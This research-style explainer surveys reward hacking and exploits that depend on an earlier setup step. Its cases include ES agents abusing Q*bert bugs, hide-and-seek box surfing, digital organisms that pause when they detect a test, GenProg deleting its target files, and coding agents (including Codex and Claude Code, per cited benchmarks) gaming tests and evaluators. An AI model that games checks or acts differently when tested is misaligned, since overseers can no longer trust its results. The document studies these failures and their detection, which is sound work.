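In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while enemies give chase. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on this and seven other Atari games with a simpler form of evolution strategies (ES) from the 1970s. Each generation had 798 altered copies of a network with 1.7 million parameters, and each copy played one episode. The algorithm then moved the policy to a weighted average of the best 50 copies, giving the copy ranked $i$ a weight proportional to $\ln 50.5 - \ln i$.

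The top copy gets 8.2% of the weight however far ahead it is. In the five-step example with $\sigma = 0.5$, only one copy in about 1,900 sets up and exploits, but about a third of generations would contain at least one. A generation with one such copy raises $a$ by 0.072 on average, and a generation without any lowers it by 0.028. Over all generations, $a$ rises by about 0.012 on average, so this selection rule favours the setup at a noise level where the plain average discourages it.

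Each of the three training runs per game used 400 processors for ten hours. The researchers found two exploits in Q\*bert by watching the trained agents play.

In one, the agent scores some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is next to it and jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows it to its death. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent loses a life but earns enough points for the kill to gain another, so it can repeat the cycle. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-authored, instead attributes the cycle to a bug that stops the game from counting the lost life. In both accounts, waiting for the enemy is a short setup for the jump. The cycle is worth repeating only because the researchers let episodes continue after a lost life, so that agents could learn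 strategies that span several lives.

The other exploit uses a bug that the original game's developers did not know about. The agent completes the first level with a particular sequence of moves, and the game fails to advance to the next. The platforms start to blink, and the agent collects points by hopping around with no obvious pattern until the episode reaches its limit of 25,000 decisions. It earned close to a million points, compared with a previous best of about 24,000.

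The agent must complete a setup sequence to trigger the bug. But finishing a level already earns points, so training would have taught the agent most of those moves without the bug. Only their particular order had to come from chance. The agent did not trigger the bug reliably. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in their opening moments.

#### Evolution and gradient methods on the same game

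| Method | Q\*bert score |
|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 4,590 |
| A3C | 13,752 |
| A2C, a variant of A3C | 15,759 |
| OpenAI's ES, one hour of training | 148 |
| OpenAI's ES as reimplemented by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, five hours, three runs | 4,300; 5,075; 12,775 |
| The simpler ES, five hours, three runs | 5,137; 16,673; 263,242 |

The first four scores come from Salimans and colleagues. Only one of the six longer ES runs shows the bug in its average score. "Five hours" is the equivalent time on 800 processors. The table does not show that evolution finds bugs that gradient methods miss, because the runs also differed in other ways. For example, Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not limit the size of each reward, as researchers who use reinforcement learning on Atari sometimes do. They noticed that their agents concentrated on whatever earned the most points, sometimes neglecting the game's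 main objective.

ES also failed to learn a useful preparation in the submarine game Seaquest, surfacing for air. Most ES runs settled on diving to the seabed and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. Surfacing interrupts the shooting but lets the agent keep scoring afterwards. Chrabaszcz and colleagues think ES has difficulty leaving an easy strategy like this, which already scores far more than random play. In the 51 games Salimans and colleagues tested, ES did better than A3C in 23 and worse in 28. On a simulated humanoid, their ES runs produced sideways and backward walking, which they never saw from a policy-gradient method.

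Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied ES to all the parameters of language models, up to 8 billion of them. They cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues, which predicts that this approach scales poorly because the exploration it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. When a method varies actions instead, the exploration needed grows with the fourth power of the horizon. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless needed only 30 copies of the model per update. On an arithmetic puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 60.5% accuracy with ES, compared with 32.5% for the best GRPO run and 20.1% for PPO, even though they tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model.

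They also report that ES hacks rewards less than reinforcement learning does. When they trained models to give concise answers, reinforcement learning tended to hack the reward unless they added a further penalty, and ES did not. They attribute this to ES optimising the average over many altered copies, because an exploit that works only at precise parameter values adds little to that average. Averaging would not prevent every exploit. In the five-step example, once more than a tenth of the copies exploit a loose checker, the average return rises steadily as $a$ and $b$ grow. Their tasks also reward a single response, so the model had no earlier step in which to set up an exploit.

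### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

The clearest setup-then-exploit strategy in a simulator came from ordinary gradient-based training. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had two teams of agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. Each episode had 240 steps. During the first 40%, the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything. At each later step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Agents got no reward for touching objects.

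Each team learned to counter the other's strategies. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Ten million episodes later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building, and the researchers expected no new strategies after that.

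After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers found a way round the locked ramps:

1. A seeker drags a box to the edge of the play area, next to a locked ramp.
2. It climbs the ramp and steps onto the box.
3. It grabs the box beneath it and moves. The simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground, so the box moves with the seeker on top.
4. It rides the box to the shelter and jumps in.

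Until the seeker sees a hider, it earns −1 per step, the same as it would for standing still. The early steps were necessary but earned nothing extra. The hiders responded with a longer preparation of their own, locking every box before they built their shelter.

Competition shortened the search for box surfing. By the time the ramps were out of reach, the seekers already knew how to drag objects, climb ramps and jump into shelters, so they needed to learn only a few new moves. Varied environments also mattered. When Baker and colleagues removed the randomly placed walls, the agents went through two to four stages of strategy instead of six.

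Training used PPO with generalised advantage estimation, $\gamma = 0.998$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, so a reward 50 steps away keeps 90% of its weight in the return, but a TD error that far away keeps only 7% of its weight in the advantage. Credit for dragging the box would therefore depend heavily on the critic. Baker and colleagues gave the critic the full state of the world, including objects the agent could not see. With the same computing budget, a critic limited to the agent's own view never got past the stage where seekers use ramps. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a critic that could not detect the loosened checker undervalued the setup. Training also never converged with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 short segments of play, which are smaller than the default of 64,000.

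Baker and colleagues list box surfing among the unwanted behaviours caused by small inaccuracies in their environment. They also saw hiders flee the play area, using boxes as shields.

#### A trap that the designers did not expect

In a variant, the seekers earned a reward of 3 for each food pellet they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. Only the hiders could move for the first 100 of 200 steps. The researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, after about 70 billion samples of training, the hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The pushing earned no immediate reward, but it reduced the hiders' later losses by keeping the seekers away from the food.

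The hiders received a penalty of 1 per step for being too close to the walls, and the researchers varied when it applied. This is close to an experiment on penalizing a setup.

| When the penalty applied | Samples until the trap appeared |
|---|---|
| Never | 35 billion |
| After the first 100 steps | 70 billion |
| Throughout the episode | 140 billion |

When the penalty applied throughout training, the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers with a long box. Penalizing the setup delayed the trapping strategy and changed its details but did not prevent it. Trapping the seekers broke no rule of the simulator, so the flaw was in how the designers had specified the game.

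### Cases from digital evolution

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 stories of surprising results from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. Many of the exploits in these stories involve a single action or one repeated motion, and only some depend on an early step.

| Case | What happened | Role of the early step |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming creatures (Karl Sims, 1994) | They twitched small body parts quickly, and errors in the simulator's arithmetic gave them free energy | None: one motion repeated |
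| Five-in-a-row on an unlimited board (1997) | A program opened with an extremely distant move, and opposing programs ran out of memory trying to represent the board | None: one action with a delayed payoff |
| Soft robots (Cheney and colleagues) | They evolved bodies of only a few cells, which made the simulator take coarser time steps, and then vibrated through the floor and drifted along | Necessary, but a feature of the body and not an action |
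| Robot arm with a disabled gripper | It pushed a box towards its base, then swept across the table so that the box forced the gripper open | Necessary, but moving the box already counted as success |
| Robot arm with a dead main motor | It turned its elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole arm round | Necessary, and repeated until the arm arrived |

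The two robot arms reached their goals, so their behaviour was more an unexpected solution than an exploit. The researchers found the dead motor because evolution was taking five times as long as before.

GenProg, a system that evolves fixes for faulty programs, produced a setup that benefited other programs as well as the one that performed it. The experiment scored each candidate by how closely its output matched a target stored in text files. One candidate deleted the target files when it ran, and the test then gave perfect scores to it and all of its peers. Selection could no longer distinguish the candidate that deleted the files from the ones that only benefited from the deletion.

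Some digital organisms evolved a two-part strategy for beating a test. In an experiment by Charles Ofria, self-copying programs competed for space, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. His system measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise.

The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to stop copying when they received them. Stopping gave no advantage by itself, and organisms that copied faster without stopping in the test were deleted, but those that did both could survive and spread. When Ofria made the test inputs match the normal environment, the organisms evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time. An organism that used them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. He finally solved the problem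 by comparing copying speeds along each line of descent.

Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Richard Lenski and others that shows how evolution can get past a setup that initially reduces fitness. The researchers rewarded organisms for performing logical functions, the hardest of which was determining whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. About half of the populations evolved it. In several cases, the line of descent included harmful mutations, two of which halved the organism's reproductive success, before a later mutation completed the function. The experiment did not involve an exploit, but it has the same structure as the five-step example because the gain depended on an earlier loss. The harmful mutations could persist because selection did not immediately remove every organism that fell behind.

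Lehman and colleagues gathered their stories through mailing lists and chose the best of 90 submissions. The collection therefore shows that such exploits can happen, but not how often. People whose experiments behaved as expected had little reason to write in, and nobody counted the runs without an exploit. The researchers infer from the number and variety of the stories that surprises are common in digital evolution, and suggest a survey to measure how common.

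### Evolutionary coding agents

Recent systems use language models to evolve programs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) defines an evolutionary coding agent by four parts: a task with an automatic evaluator, a collection of candidate programs, language models that rewrite them, and a search procedure that chooses which programs to build on.

These systems assign credit to a whole program and, through it, to the edits that produced it. Suppose one edit loosens a checker and a later edit exploits the change, with the same scores as in the five-step example. A search that keeps only the best program would discard the first edit, because 0.9 is less than 1. The strategy can survive if the search also keeps weaker programs, as Lenski's populations did. A language model can also avoid the problem by making both changes in one edit, which a random mutation would rarely do.

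*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports exploits of an evaluator. A language model keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text it has read, and the researchers used OpenEvolve to evolve rules for what to drop when the cache is full. Their evaluator accepted each program's list of entries to keep without checking that its length matched the cache budget, and the search exploited this gap with a program that in effect did nothing. Markers showed which part of the code the model proposing edits could rewrite, but they did not help because OpenEvolve did not enforce them for this kind of edit and its default prompt did not mention them.

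In another run, the search found a legitimate improvement at iteration 1,073 but did not keep it, and a second hack had appeared by iteration 1,264. The researchers reported the earlier program as their result and added the missing length check. Both hacks depended on the lack of that check, so they were more like Sims's twitching creatures than like box surfing.

A single hack can do more damage in an evolving population than in a one-off attempt. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a program with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that its descendants fill the population and further search becomes useless. In its system, Vesper, a separate agent reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation and removes any it judges to be hacks from the pool of parents. Like a judge that scores each step, this agent would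 stop a program that only loosens a checker if it recognised the change as setup for a later exploit.

The search procedure may affect reward hacking less than the model that writes the code does. *SpecBench* compared three ways of organising repeated attempts by coding agents, including one that carried the best candidate forward at each step, and found that the choice mattered less than the underlying model's capability.

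Benchmarks now measure how often agents cheat, which the older stories do not show. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy, and looked for it with hidden tests, a language-model judge and a check for edited test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both engaged in explicit reward hacking. The judge worked well on clear cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only a little.

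*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every model it tested tried to hack the reward, even in an environment hardened against hacking, and that the attempts recurred across problems. The researchers came across this while looking for useful training tasks. They ran each task repeatedly and chose those with high variance in reward, since a task that a model only sometimes solves is at the edge of its ability. But a task that a model passes only when an exploit succeeds also has high variance, so this method could favour tasks with exploitable flaws.

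## Planners that exploit errors in a learned model

Karl Sims's swimming creatures drew free energy from a simulator that people had written. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns its own simulator from experience. This simulator, called a world model, predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. The agent then searches for a good plan inside the model, or trains a policy on episodes the model generates.

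An agent can search through millions of imagined episodes without acting in the real environment, but its model is accurate only where the agent has enough data. A plan that passes through a badly predicted state can have a high predicted reward and still fail in reality. Researchers use the term "model exploitation" for cases where an agent learns or chooses such a plan.

### Why the best-looking plan is overestimated

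Suppose a planner compares several plans that each have a true value of 1. The model's estimate for each plan is right on average but has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate.

| Plans compared | Average estimate for the chosen plan | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1 |
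| 1,000 | 1.32 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.49 | 1 |

Each estimate is unbiased, but the planner picks the plan with the highest one, which is likely to be an overestimate. Taking the maximum in Q-learning causes the same upward error. The errors can also make the planner miss a better plan. If one of the 1,000 plans is actually worth 1.2, the planner chooses it only about 12% of the time, because one of the other 999 usually has a higher estimate.

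The overestimate also grows with the length of the plan. Suppose each step offers two actions with equal real rewards, and the model's prediction for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The plan with the highest predicted reward takes the action with the higher error at every step, so its overestimate grows by 0.056 per step on average, reaching 0.28 after five steps and 5.6 after a hundred. If the agent picked actions without using the model, the errors would partly cancel, leaving a typical total error of 1.0 after a hundred steps.

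Mistakes about the next state add to this, because each prediction starts from the one before. A model that gets the next state right 99% of the time predicts a whole 100-step episode correctly only 37% of the time.

### How a wrong prediction becomes a setup

Suppose the checker in the five-step example is sound, and "set up" does nothing except lower the reward by 0.1. The agent has learned from old data that exploiting a loose checker earns 2, but it has never tried "set up". Its model must still predict what that action does. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues modeled an action with no data as equally likely to lead to every state. The equivalent here is an even chance that the checker comes loose.

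If the model gives "set up" a probability $q$ of loosening the checker, and the agent exploits a loose checker and submits otherwise, the predicted value is

$$-0.1 + 2q + (1-q) = 0.9 + q$$

"Work" is worth 1, so the planner sets up whenever $q$ exceeds 0.1. At $q = 0.5$, the model values the setup at 1.4. In the real environment the agent finds the checker intact, submits honestly and earns 0.9. An agent that followed a fixed plan without looking at the checker would choose to set up and exploit if $q$ exceeded 0.55. It would then try the exploit with the checker intact and end with −0.1.

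The early action leads to a state that the model predicts wrongly, and the later action collects a reward that exists only in the model. In a maze example from *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), an imagined route reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. The agent first has to walk to the part of the wall where the model is wrong.

As with the overestimates in Q-learning, the agent corrects such errors only if it keeps acting in the real environment.

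### An agent that cheated its own model

The best-known case is in *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent on a scenario from the video game Doom where monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The return is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and the scenario counts as solved if the average return over 100 episodes exceeds 750.

Training began with 10,000 recorded episodes of random play. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller with 1,088 parameters using only these predictions.

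In early experiments, the controller learned to move so that the monsters never fired in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Each of these movements earned no more than any other step the agent survived, but together they worked as a setup by removing later dangers. The controller could also read the internal state of the predicting network, which Ha and Schmidhuber think made such tricks easier to find. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

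To counter this, they made the model more random. The second network predicts a range of possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the model samples from that range. The table gives average scores with their standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
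| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents scored almost perfectly in the model and no better than random play in the game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at the lowest temperature, 0.10, the imagined monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. Nearly any policy would get a perfect score there, so the result is not evidence of a clever exploit. The policy that made fireballs disappear is better evidence that training tends to find policies that exploit the model's errors.

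More randomness makes a trick that depends on precise predictions unreliable. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the model because the noisy model was harder. Too much randomness makes the model too hard to learn in, and the score fell at 1.30, though it also varied less. Finding the best temperature required testing agents in the real game, which a learned model is supposed to reduce.

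*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, points out that learned models can run faster than many traditional environments. That speed gives developers a reason to use them even if they have to guard against such errors.

### A wrong model and a wrong reward

Within the learned model, model exploitation looks like reward hacking, since in both cases the agent earns a high predicted return in a way nobody intended. They differ when the agent acts in the real environment. If the model wrongly predicts that the checker can be loosened, an agent that expects a return of 1.9 gets 0.9. If the checker really can be loosened, the agent gets the full 1.9 while leaving the designer with an empty file. Comparing predicted and real returns therefore catches model exploitation but misses reward hacking.

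More data corrects the learned model's errors about the checker, but if the checker itself is flawed, more data strengthens the model's prediction that the exploit will work. An accurate model also lets a planner join pieces of separate episodes into a complete exploit, as Q-learning can.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation and reward hacking in the same way. A learned model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the real environment ranks them the other way round. Reward hacking is the same reversal between two reward functions instead of two sets of transitions. The paper proves that any case of model exploitation can be restated as reward hacking with a suitable second reward function, but that some cases of reward hacking cannot be restated as model exploitation. For example, if one reward function gives reward for pressing the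 left button and another for pressing the right, no error about the next state could reverse the ranking.

A myopic agent that knows the reward function cannot exploit errors in the predicted transitions, because it ignores the states its actions lead to. It can still exploit flaws in the reward function.

The paper's main theorem applies when the policies under consideration include every small variation of at least one policy that uses all its actions. Any learned model whose ranking of those policies differs from the true ranking will then reverse the order of some pair, even if the planner considers only nearly optimal policies. But the theorem counts reversals of any size, and the paper acknowledges that small, rare ones are unlikely to be a safety concern. The theorem also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

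### How far ahead to plan with an imperfect model

If errors accumulate along a plan, a shorter planning horizon could give better results even when late rewards matter in full. Jiang and colleagues tested this by separating two discount factors. They used the evaluation factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ to measure a policy's real performance and the planning factor $\gamma$ to plan inside the model. The planning loss is the real value the agent gives up by following the model's best policy instead of the truly best one, measured at the starting state where the gap is largest.

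They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this loss is no more than

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $n$ is the number of times the agent has observed the outcome of each action in each state. The first term is the loss from ignoring late rewards, which shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ rises to $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second term is the loss from the model's errors. It grows with $\gamma$, partly because more policies can then be optimal, and shrinks as $n$ grows. The best $\gamma$ should therefore be an intermediate value that rises with $n$.

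The bound explains this trade-off but is a poor estimate of the actual loss. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$, no policy can lose more than 100, and the first term alone is 90 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Arumugam and colleagues calculated that, for small random environments, the bound is lowest at an intermediate discount factor only with between about 50,000 and 900,000 samples.

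In experiments, the trade-off appears with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, and built models from 5 to 50 episodes of ten random actions each. As they raised the planning discount factor, the chosen policy did steadily better in the model, but its real performance improved and then worsened. The best discount factor was on average well below the true 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data in almost every environment. Choosing the discount factor by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from the model, worked nearly as well as the best fixed choice at every data size.

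They found the same pattern in a tree-search program that samples trajectories from an accurate simulator. Its predictions were imperfect only because it sampled a limited number of trajectories. An intermediate search depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of trajectories rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Arumugam and colleagues reproduced the result for the discount factor and found two other ways to get the same benefit. One was to plan as if the agent will sometimes act at random. This spoils plans that depend on exact predictions, much as a higher temperature does. An intermediate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as data increased.

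The other was to use a smaller policy network. They trained a model of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently, on 40,000 episodes, and then trained policies inside it with hidden layers of 1 to 2,000 units. Larger networks kept scoring better in the model, but in the real game scores fell beyond about 250 units.

One of their theorems connects these results to the maximum over noisy estimates. It shows that the loss is at most the loss from leaving good policies out of the search, plus twice the largest gap between any searched policy's value in the model and its real value. Searching more policies reduces the first term but can increase the second, because there are more chances for a large error.

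Khetarpal and colleagues considered an agent that faces a series of related tasks and uses the earlier ones to improve its model of the next. Their bound on the average loss falls as the number of tasks grows, and the better model lets the agent plan further ahead.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how long a horizon a given model error allows. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, and the model puts at most a share $\delta$ of the probability on the wrong next states for any action. The model and reality then cannot rank two policies in opposite orders by more than $\varepsilon$ each, as long as $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no more than

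$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a model error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps, about ten times as long, requires cutting the error by a factor of 100, to 0.01%.

### Short rollouts from real states

Developers can also limit how many steps the model predicts before starting again from a real state. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) proposed a method called MBPO in *When to Trust Your Model*. It starts each imagined rollout from a state the agent has actually visited and continues for only a few steps. Using many short rollouts instead of a few long ones gives errors less time to build up.

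In simulated robot tasks, MBPO learned much faster than methods without a model. On the four-legged Ant, its performance after 300,000 real steps matched that of a leading model-free method after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the length of the rollouts made a clear difference:

- Lengthening the rollouts gradually from 1 step to 15 worked best.
- A fixed length of one step kept much of the benefit.
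- Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate, but trained worse policies than shorter ones.
- Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

Janner and colleagues then ran a trained Hopper policy in both the model and the real simulator. The returns were closely correlated, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. If an agent were exploiting its model, the model would overestimate the return instead. Their method also used several models at once, so short rollouts may not fully explain this result.

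The drawbacks of short rollouts are less clear. *Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL* (2022) describes them as accurate but of little help to efficiency, and long ones as helpful at first but likely to produce a worse final policy. In Hopper, however, even single-step rollouts helped a great deal, and *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* (2020) also found that they were mostly the best choice in its environments. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) lets each rollout continue until it leaves the region where the model is accurate enough, which requires a reliable estimate of where that region ends.

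MBPO's short rollouts, like $n$-step returns, do not shorten the optimisation horizon, because the learner bootstraps from value estimates. The agent can still learn a real exploit whose reward comes long after the setup.

The agent could still learn a false setup. In the five-step example, if it already knows from real episodes that a loose checker is worth 2, one imagined step in which the checker comes loose is enough.

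### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble is a group of models trained on different samples of the data. Their predictions are usually similar where data is plentiful and different where it is scarce. MBPO picks one member at random for each prediction, so a policy cannot rely on the errors of any single model.

Suppose the agent has five models of the five-step example, and consider two cases, with "work" worth 1 throughout. In the first, "set up" does nothing, but one model wrongly predicts that it loosens the checker. In the second, "set up" is honest preparation that makes a reward of 2 available, and four of the five models have learned this.

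| How the planner values "set up" | One model wrongly predicts a benefit | Four models correctly predict a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One model at random | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Lowest value from any model | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Real value | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Picking a model at random reduces the overestimate from 1.9 to 1.1, which is still enough to make the planner set up. Taking the lowest value avoids the false setup but also rejects the useful setup. Neither rule helps if all five models make the same mistake. An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for training.

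The second rule is a simple form of pessimism. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two common versions, one that penalises the agent for entering states where the model is uncertain and one that keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data. Both reduce exploration and generalisation beyond the data, which are the main reasons for learning a model.

### Repairing the model

Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose correcting the model instead of avoiding its weak spots. A person picks the more physically realistic of two imagined rollouts, and training adjusts the model to make that rollout more likely. The person has to judge realism, not task performance. Someone asked which rollout does the task better might prefer the one in which the agent arrives sooner by walking through the wall, and training on that preference would reinforce the exploit.

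Each comparison carries so little information that training a model from scratch took about a million labels to match the accuracy reached with 1,000 observed transitions. RENEW, a more efficient method, asks for comparisons in states where an ensemble of models disagrees. With 1,600 labels, it raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in 10×10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when states were chosen uniformly at random. In 20×20 mazes, it raised the share from 87.9% to 94.9%.

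In the experiments that trained models from scratch, the labels came from a program with access to the true dynamics rather than from people. The maze results show how accurate the model became, but not how often an agent trained in the repaired model would still find a way through a wall.

### Larger world models

Recent systems train policies inside much larger learned models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* names the Dreamer series and MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Developers judge these models by how accurately they predict or how well the resulting agent performs. The paper's theory implies that a model with low prediction error can still rank policies in the wrong order, but the paper does not measure how often this happens in the large systems.

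Poor results on long plans can also come from a flawed objective rather than model exploitation. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a planner whose success rate fell from 94% for goals 25 steps away to 26% for goals 100 steps away. Replacing the planner's objective with one based on time raised the success rate to 98% at both distances. The model had been accurate enough, but the original objective was a poor measure of which states the agent could reach.

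A language model can also simulate the environment by predicting the output of commands. An agent trained in this simulation could learn a series of commands that makes the language model output a passing test result, even though the same commands would fail on a real computer. This is an extrapolation from games and mazes. The safe-horizon formula does not directly apply here because it assumes a finite set of states.
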